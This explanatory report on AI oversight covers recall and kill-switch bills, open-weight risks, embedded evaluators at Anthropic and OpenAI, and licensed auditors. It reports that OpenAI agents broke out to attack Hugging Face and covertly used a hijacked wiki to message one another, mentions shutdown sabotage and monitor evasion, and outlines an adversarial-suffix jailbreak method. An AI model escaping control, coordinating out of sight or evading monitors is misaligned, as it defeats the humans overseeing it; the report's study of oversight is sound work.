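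A public investigator would probably be slower than METR, which published its report four weeks after agreeing terms with OpenAI. Crash investigations often take more than a year. By the time a full investigation of a model ended, the developer might have replaced the model twice. A public body could publish the basic facts within a few weeks and continue investigating the causes.

### Restricting access, rollback and recall

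If an investigation finds a fault in a hosted model, the mildest remedy is to restrict access. The developer can suspend an account, tighten a filter or reserve a risky capability for approved customers. It can also roll the model back to an earlier version. Rollback is quick, but the earlier version may have the same fault and may not work properly with software customers have built around the newer one.

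A recall takes the model away from everyone, as happened to Fable 5 in June. This can cause harm if a hospital or a power company relies on the model. Fines do not repair a model already in use, but they give developers a reason to be more careful and to obey orders.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, would make some of these remedies mandatory. Large AI companies would have to be able to cut off users and shut down their models. They would have 15 days to report incidents such as a model sabotaging a shutdown command, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Companies would have to report these incidents even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would cover far more near misses than SB 53 does.

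After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, which would help investigators, and the government would have to verify that it had obeyed. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, which would not suspend the order, and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Fines for ignoring an order could reach $20 million a day. At that rate, a company with $500 million in annual AI revenue, the minimum for coverage, would owe a year's AI revenue after 25 days.

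This procedure would be much clearer than the one the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. But the secretary could issue an order only after an incident, so an alarming test result would not be enough. The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face attack was part of a structured test, and the government could reply that the test ended when the agents left OpenAI's systems. The bill's text is dated July 13, before the attack became public, which may explain why it does not deal with this problem.

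### Why no one can recall an open-weight model

None of these remedies works on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, because the developer does not control them. The developer can publish a corrected version, but an attacker has no reason to install it. Hosting sites can delete the file, but anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere. A court can fine the developer, but a fine does not remove the existing copies.

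The Kill Switch Act would do little about this. It covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so it apparently wouldn't cover a developer that only published the weights. The government could order a large cloud company to stop hosting the model, which would at least make it harder to use for people without powerful computers. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

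A check before release is therefore worth much more for an open-weight model. Suppose a fault causes 10 units of harm a month and monitors take three months to find it. If the model is hosted and the developer acts at once, the total harm is 30 units. If people keep using downloaded copies for three years, it is 360, so finding the fault before release would prevent twelve times as much harm. Both figures assume equally heavy use, and better defences might reduce the harm over time. The calculation also ignores the benefits of open-weight models.

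If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, testers should examine the model without its safeguards and after retraining it for harmful purposes, because some users will remove the safeguards and retrain it themselves. The developer could also offer the model as a hosted service for a few months before publishing the weights. This would give monitors time to find some of the faults that testers missed, though it would not reveal what people might do once they could retrain the model. The delay would hurt developers who compete by releasing their weights quickly, and it would make most sense for the most capable models.

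### What outsiders can see, and the cost to privacy

After a model is released, regulators receive confidential incident reports and, in the EU, can demand internal documents and access to the model. Independent researchers can test the public version and look for traces that AI agents leave on the internet. Neither group normally sees how millions of people use the model.

Researchers used public traces to discover that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring of 2026 and written about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on September 5, ten days after METR published a report in which it had not been allowed to consider whether the Hugging Face break-in was part of a wider pattern. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI has also filed an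 incident report about it with the EU, but the Commission would not say when. Without that date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported the incident "without undue delay" or only after other people had discovered it.

Seeing more would mean looking at private conversations. People ask AI models about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems, and removing their names does not always hide who they are. Automatic filters reduce the number of conversations people have to read, but they make mistakes. Suppose 1,000 out of 100 million conversations a day are dangerous, and a filter catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 900 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged conversations would be dangerous. Reading them all would invade many people's privacy, and sending them all to a government would be worse.

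Most monitoring doesn't require this. A regulator could learn a lot from regular counts of blocked requests, successful jailbreaks and suspended accounts, as long as companies counted them the same way. Researchers could study summaries, or conversations that users agreed to share. Logs of a company's own tests are less sensitive because they usually contain no customers' conversations. Those logs would have been enough to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Developers could keep customers' logs for a limited time and let outside investigators open the relevant ones only after a serious incident, with a court's permission and a record of who read them.

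## Review by independent researchers

Independent researchers generally have no legal right to see anything inside an AI company, and they can read its logs only if someone gives them access. Many test the publicly available products. Some test models by invitation shortly before release. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began letting a few work inside the company as embedded assessors.

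| | Uninvited researcher | Invited tester | Embedded assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects them? | They select themselves | The developer | The developer |
| What do they see? | The public product, or the weights of an open-weight model | Early versions of a model, for a limited time | Selected internal models, records and staff |
| What may they publish? | Anything the law and the terms of service allow | What the access agreement allows | Their conclusions, usually after the developer has removed confidential details |
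| What happens if they find a fault? | They can tell the developer, the public or both | The developer can fix it before launch, but doesn't have to | The developer decides what to do; some assessors can go to a board committee |

The same group can work in more than one of these ways. METR lists 15 evaluation reports on frontier models since March 2023. It worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three, on models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, were done without any company's involvement.

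### Testing without an invitation

Anyone with an account can look for faults in a chatbot, and anyone with enough computing power can examine the internals of an open-weight model. In 2023, Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University and several colleagues used open-weight models to attack closed ones. They wrote a program that added meaningless-looking text to a harmful request, then used the open-weight models' internals to revise the text until those models stopped refusing. The researchers then sent the resulting prompts to closed models. In their most successful set-up, Google's PaLM 2 complied with 66% of the harmful requests, and Anthropic's Claude 2 with about 2%.

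The developers had trained these models to refuse such requests, but an attack developed on one group's model worked on another company's model. Uninvited researchers also discovered the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over in the spring of 2026.

AI companies' terms of service often forbid customers to bypass a model's safety measures, and a company that notices a researcher trying may close the account, which can end a study halfway through. In the United States, researchers also face some legal risk from laws against unauthorised access to computers and against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. But companies can still sue, and it is unclear whether the policy covers studies of racist answers or bad medical advice, which are not security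 flaws in the usual sense.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for independent research on AI models. Companies would promise not to sue people who tested their models in good faith and reported faults responsibly. They would also promise not to close those people's accounts, and might let universities vouch for them. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. The promise about accounts probably matters more, because a company can ban an account automatically and at no cost, while suing an academic would be slow and embarrassing.

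A year later, Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a central body that would pass each report to every developer the flaw might affect. This would help with attacks like Zou's, which work on several companies' models at once.

Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past its filters, and it is working with partners on a common scale for rating these methods. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs such reward programmes, published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research. The statement protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have signed up to it. Reward programmes also tend to cover the faults a company already wants to hear about. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a danger, but it does not stop a developer from banning an outside researcher.

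The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks such as the spread of illegal content. The right covers only services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. A chatbot is therefore outside these rules unless the Commission designates it or it forms part of a designated service. Even then, researchers have a right to data about the service, but not to the model's weights. The AI Act gives researchers no similar right, though the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

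### Invited testing before release

OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, testers examined whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. In a survey of developers' safety practices by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that testers of an earlier model, o3, had received both early versions and launch candidates. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage, and compares the model with its predecessors and with pre-release versions.

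The developer chooses the testers, the model versions they get and how long they have. It often publishes the results in its own system card. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free access to the models and free use of them.

A developer doesn't have to act on what invited testers find, and the testers can't always check whether it has. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that outside testers could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. A tester who finds a flaw in an early version may therefore have to trust the developer that the released version doesn't have it.

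Secrecy is another difficulty, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its model to answer them well, and the model's weights may leak if a tester gets them. In 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by Miles Brundage, tried a solution with Google. Both parties approved the testing program in advance, and the hardware confirmed that it was running only that program. AVERI's encrypted questions and the weights of Google's Gemini model then went into a sealed part of Google's computers. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The trial showed that the method was workable, but according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score for Gemini.

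In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model just before release is not enough, however well testers do it. Some of the worst dangers may arise earlier, while the company is using the model in-house. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model that staff are running. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo was trying to become an embedded assessor at the time, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But the Hugging Face break-in supports it, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it.

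METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Outside review can also improve what a developer publishes about itself. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, Anthropic was planning to revise it. METR published both its original review and a second one that accounted for the expected changes, and explained the differences.

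### The autumn negotiations

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman promised something similar for OpenAI on September 12.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, replied on September 18 with an open letter setting out its conditions. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter asked that evaluators have the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as a company's own assessors. It also asked that they be free to publish their results, able to reach the company's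 board and safe from retaliation, and that each company bring in several evaluators with different specialities and points of view.

OpenAI published its own principles a few days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the principles included time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such a delay is normal in computer security, where an early announcement can help attackers. It makes less sense for a finding about how a company is run, which an attacker could not exploit.

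Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the private talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies had publicly promised evaluators editorial independence weeks before. They were worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having company staff watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

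Until at least October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports from firms new to the work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes secret details and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

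The companies' worry about leaks is at least partly justified. Attackers stole a key from METR in March 2026 and used it to run up a large bill on public models. In May, others tried to reach its internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. The facts that companies want to keep secret are often also evidence of risk. For instance, the amount of computing power used in a training run would interest both competitors and anyone trying to work out how fast AI is improving.

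### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its terms for METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories set in advance, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that Anthropic also decides what falls into them.

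This arrangement comes close to the access the open letter asked for. Anthropic compares it to that of examiners who work inside large banks. However, Anthropic could end METR's access, while bank examiners answer to a public authority that the bank cannot dismiss.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which shows what outside researchers can do when they work inside a company. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, where they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

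METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less finely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

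The confidence interval includes 2, so the scores alone were not enough to determine whether Anthropic had crossed its research threshold. Five days after METR published its report, Anthropic stated that it had crossed the threshold. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny made Anthropic's earlier position harder to maintain, though METR's report may not have caused the change.

The public cannot check most of this. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and state whether its conclusions depended on that evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. But for this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. That right is much broader than the one it described in October, so the November report is a poor guide to how the narrower terms will work.

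According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks earlier in 2026 attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture, and conceded when it announced the deal that such arrangements should not work this way. In October, Anthropic said that evaluators need, among other things, independence, which includes not depending on the developer for money. One contract may not matter much to a firm as large as Accenture, but a paid evaluator whose client can approve its reports is close to being a consultant.

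### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. All four will focus on whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether its safeguards would catch them if they did not.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for attempts by models to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They want to know whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models in-house, and whether it would show up in the models' written reasoning.

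METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will be able to test versions of the model saved at different points in the run, and to read records of what the model did and what OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of the monitors.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI find and fix faults during training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

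*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit Transluce, gives the most detailed account of the terms. In a six-week project beginning in early December, Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat on tasks. It will get access to a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff, along with their raw reasoning, many old transcripts and some of the company's safety documents. It can ask for more, and will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

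OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report, and Transluce can disclose whether the removals affected its conclusions. But Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only in-house, even if it finds that one is prone to the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack. It could report such a finding to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report and which Transluce can approach directly. This arrangement meets the open letter's condition about access to the board and should make it harder for managers to hide a bad result.

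The rules on talking to staff are stricter than Altman's promise suggested. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who thinks managers are ignoring a danger is unlikely to raise it with OpenAI involved. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours but lets the company withhold confirmation of something true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits its conclusions.

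Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader access. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's pledge.

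### Strengths and weaknesses

Independent researchers cover a much wider range of harms than governments do. The American order deals only with hacking, and CAISI concentrates on national security. Researchers outside government also study child safety, manipulation, bias and bad medical advice. They use different methods, so one group may find what another has missed. But their results can be hard to compare, as Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has pointed out. She added that the software around a weaker model can make it outperform a stronger one, so two groups testing the same model with different tools may reach different conclusions.

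The embedded programmes are much narrower. OpenAI's four assessors will mostly study whether models work against their developer. This question is important, and outsiders can hardly investigate it, but the researchers with the least access are left to study the widest range of harms. A company could make itself look open by welcoming experts on a distant danger while banning the accounts of people who study how its chatbot talks to teenagers.

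Researchers also publish much more than government testers. CAISI rarely releases detailed results, and Chinese regulators do not publish test scores. METR's reports give reasons, uncertainties and the terms of its access, so readers can judge how much to trust them. The assessors' right to disclose what a company has removed or refused is valuable because it makes a refusal embarrassing. But this right has limits. Cotra points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so two competent assessors could interpret the same evidence differently. If a company has removed most of that evidence, the public has to trust the judgement of the assessor it allowed in.

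None of these researchers can compel a developer to do anything, so they cannot demand documents, question unwilling employees or delay a release. Small teams also have to choose what to examine. METR's work on the November report added up to only about half a year of one person's time. Gyges argues that METR has neither the staff nor the independence to be a meaningful check on Anthropic.

Assessors' dependence on developers' goodwill may be the more serious weakness, because it can affect what they write even if nobody asks them to change anything, as the Hugging Face investigators acknowledged. It is encouraging that METR got deeper access to Anthropic after criticising it sharply. But Anthropic had publicly promised to give evaluators that access, and a company under more financial pressure might behave differently. If several developers had to admit assessors chosen by someone else,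 an assessor would risk much less by writing a harsh report.

Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public money would reduce evaluators' need for free computing power from the companies they assess. A legal right of access would help more, because a developer could not withdraw access after a bad report.

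## Private auditors under public licence

If the law required developers to give assessors access, a developer could not withdraw it after a bad report. Some American laws and bills would require this access and assign the assessments to private bodies. Where these bodies are licensed, a public authority decides which organisations are competent and independent enough to examine developers, and the government decides how to respond to their findings. American legislators call such a body an independent verification organization (IVO), and it could be anything from a large accounting firm to a small consultancy.

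Private bodies can pay more than CAISI and change their tests without waiting for legislation. The government also needs fewer specialists if it supervises a few auditors instead of testing every model itself. The main danger is that auditors come to depend on the companies they examine.

### From the licence to the report

The leading federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, the bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California's SB 53, and its heavier duties depend partly on a company's development spending. Only "very large" developers would need an IVO. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act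 Is Congress's Best* describes these as companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years. Probably only a handful of companies would qualify.

The Commerce Department would license the IVOs. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that a licensing authority can already check an applicant's expertise and quality controls, but can't yet insist on proven test methods because few exist. They would license each organisation only for particular kinds of work, since a firm that can evaluate an AI tutor for schools may know nothing about cyberattacks. They also think the licensing authority should not be an organisation that evaluates AI. An earlier draft of the federal bill would have made CAISI, which tests models, the licensing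 authority. If CAISI and an IVO had both missed the same fault, CAISI would have found it awkward to punish the IVO.

The developer would then choose an IVO from the licence holders. It might reasonably want a firm that already understands its systems, but it might also want a lenient one.

The IVO would have access to the developer's full operations and company records, far more than the outside researchers had when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the IVO write a plan before testing that lists its questions, the version of the system and the evidence it needs. A company that refused a request would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitration authority would make a final, binding decision. An IVO that still lacked evidence could report that it was unable to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding information. Kalkar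 and colleagues cite a Michigan case in which the state's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its own algorithm and could not give auditors complete or timely answers.

With this evidence, the IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. This goes further than checking whether a company followed its own rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor could ask whether Anthropic had applied its threshold for automated research correctly, and also whether a doubling in the rate of progress was the right threshold. Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, praises the bill for setting one public standard and letting IVOs compete to improve their methods. But "acceptable" is vague, and if two IVOs interpreted it differently, developers would have a reason to hire the more lenient one.

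Every six months, the IVO would send its assessment to the developer and to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security at the same time. This would stop a developer from bargaining over the report before the government saw it, but simple mistakes could also reach the government uncorrected. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a formal chance to correct errors of fact. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading company's model releases at about two months, so a developer might release three models between reports.

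The government, rather than the IVO, would have the power to act on a bad report. The commerce secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only in-house, according to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. Anthropic has offered Congress a draft bill with a much higher threshold for intervention. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report would have fallen far short of that threshold, because METR criticised the report severely but still guessed that the risk was low.

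An IVO could lose its licence if its work proved unreliable. To check that work, Kalkar and colleagues propose that the authority re-examine a random selection of assessments, plus some of those with the highest stakes and any that drew credible complaints. An IVO whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failures could not take new work. Authorities may hesitate to revoke a licence if only a few firms can do the assessments. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, after the scandal over its audits of the energy company Enron, the number of giant accounting firms fell from five to four, and regulators have worried about losing another ever since.

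### The laws and bills

| | Status | Who must have an audit? | Who approves the auditors? | What do they assess? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody | The state's Government Operations Agency | Mainly the safety of models |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Nobody | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs | AI systems, against the state's risk standards |
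| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | Nobody; the law sets criteria | Compliance with the law |
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee | Very large frontier developers, every six months | Commerce Department | Whether safeguards and governance are adequate |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Large frontier developers, every six months | CAISI | Compliance with the developer's framework, and whether the framework is adequate |

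California licenses auditors without requiring audits, and Illinois requires audits without licensing auditors. Only the federal proposals do both.

Under California's SB 813, an organisation earns designation as an independent verification organisation (IVO) by showing "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Kalkar and colleagues report that would-be IVOs must have this designation by 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Developers may volunteer for an assessment if customers or insurers start asking for one, but a company that expects a bad result can decline.

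Connecticut offers companies more of an incentive, because a company that passes an assessment in the state's pilot programme can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This could encourage careful companies to take part. It could also help a company defend a system that had changed considerably since the IVO examined it, unless courts checked which version had passed.

In Illinois, the audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports. California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI but do not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).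 Only the Illinois attorney general can seek penalties under the Illinois law, of up to $3 million per violation. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators moved the start from 2027 to 2028 and clarified the audit rules after Anthropic and others raised concerns.

Illinois requires auditors to be financially independent of the developers they examine. But according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, developers must hire their own auditors, so an auditor would still depend on the developer for its fee. An auditor designated in California might be an obvious choice, but it would have to meet Illinois's own criteria.

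The Great American AI Act was the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act and had the same lead sponsors. According to their summary, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, it would have required every large frontier developer to retain a licensed IVO, while the FRONTIER Act requires this only of very large ones. The draft was 269 pages long, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

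The FRONTIER Act is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. The act would also prevent states from passing new laws on audits of frontier developers, which would apparently spare Illinois's law but stop other states from copying it. Ohio has a bill for a voluntary IVO licence, and Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

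### How much assurance an audit gives

An auditor who spent a week reading documents should not be able to issue the same certificate as one who spent six months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show this difference to people who rely on audits. AAL-1, which they recommend as the starting point for frontier AI generally, mainly covers a particular system. The access in the FRONTIER Act looks closest to AAL-2, which covers the company as a whole. An IVO could therefore find that a developer's safeguards were adequate on the evidence it saw but, unlike an auditor at AAL-4, could not rule out that the company had hidden something important. A public summary that omitted this limitation would greatly overstate the assurance the audit provided.

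Under the proposal, auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots or help with self-harm. For each, they would check whether the company's claims were true and compare its practices with its policies, the law and industry best practice. They would choose their own measures instead of merely confirming the company's results. The board, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, and the public might see a shortened version.

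Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to supervise the accountants who audit listed companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the nonprofit's standards. Governments could create demand for audits without a general mandate by requiring them from companies that sell AI to hospitals or the military. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that could become auditors, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have useful experience and an interest in the market.

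### The case for a wider scope

Most of these laws and bills focus on frontier developers and catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this would produce auditors who are good at answering developers' questions but of little help to the hospitals, schools and employers that use AI. The same model might draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent assessment. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a particular version, setting and use, so a good result in one hospital would not automatically apply in another.

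In the main example, a company builds a tutoring program on a frontier model. The IVO would need to understand AI and education. It would study how the frontier model was made, how pupils used the tutor and what they complained about. The model's developer and the tutoring company would each receive findings about their own part without seeing the other's secrets. Schools and parents would get less detailed results, and every assessment would produce a public statement of its scope, result and limitations.

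They are right that ordinary harms will be far more common than catastrophes, but the supply of auditors is limited. Freedman and Hadfield think groups such as METR and the large audit firms already have much of the necessary expertise, and that what is missing is a system that rewards independent evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues say there are few qualified evaluators, and many of them are developers' own staff. METR's November report on Anthropic took about half a year of one person's time and covered only the pace of AI research. An IVO would have to assess a much larger set of safeguards in full twice a year, so a shortage seems likely. Auditing the tutor would make the shortage only slightly worse, because most of that work needs teachers and classroom researchers rather than people who can test a model for hacking.

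The number of new institutions is a bigger problem. Besides IVOs and their licensing authority, Kalkar and colleagues want an arbitration authority, a fund administrator, panels to review disputed findings, and separate bodies to certify evaluators and validate test methods. Each would guard against a particular conflict of interest, but most don't exist yet, and a dispute that went through several of them could continue after the model was no longer in use. A legislature could begin with the licensing authority and the fund, since the evidence for changing how auditors get paid is unusually good.

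### Who pays the auditor

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that could not get the top rating from one agency could try another, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities backed by risky mortgages. The agencies also made honest mistakes about house prices, so this history alone does not show how much the payment system affected the ratings.

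An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, provides better evidence. Gujarat required many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

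They chose about half the plants at random and left the others under the old rules. For the chosen plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the choice of people. The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the normal differences between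 plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at the same time, so it does not show how much each change contributed. Paying auditors from a pool might achieve little if nobody repeated their measurements. The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator could punish them. An IVO's report would probably have less effect on a developer if the government rarely acted on unfavourable reports.

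Developers' hold over auditors could be even stronger than the plants', because there are so few developers. If three IVOs shared five very large developers as clients, each developer would provide an average of 60% of an IVO's income from this work (3 ÷ 5). An IVO would then have a strong financial reason to avoid writing a harsh report that might lose it a client.

Repeating some tests at random would help, as it did in Gujarat. If the licensing authority repeated one test in five, an auditor who invented ten results would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them repeated (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Repeating a test is in one way easier with AI than with pollution, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model, while smoke disperses. But a model's answers vary from run to run, so the authority would need to repeat the test several times, because a single different result would not prove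 that the auditor had cheated.

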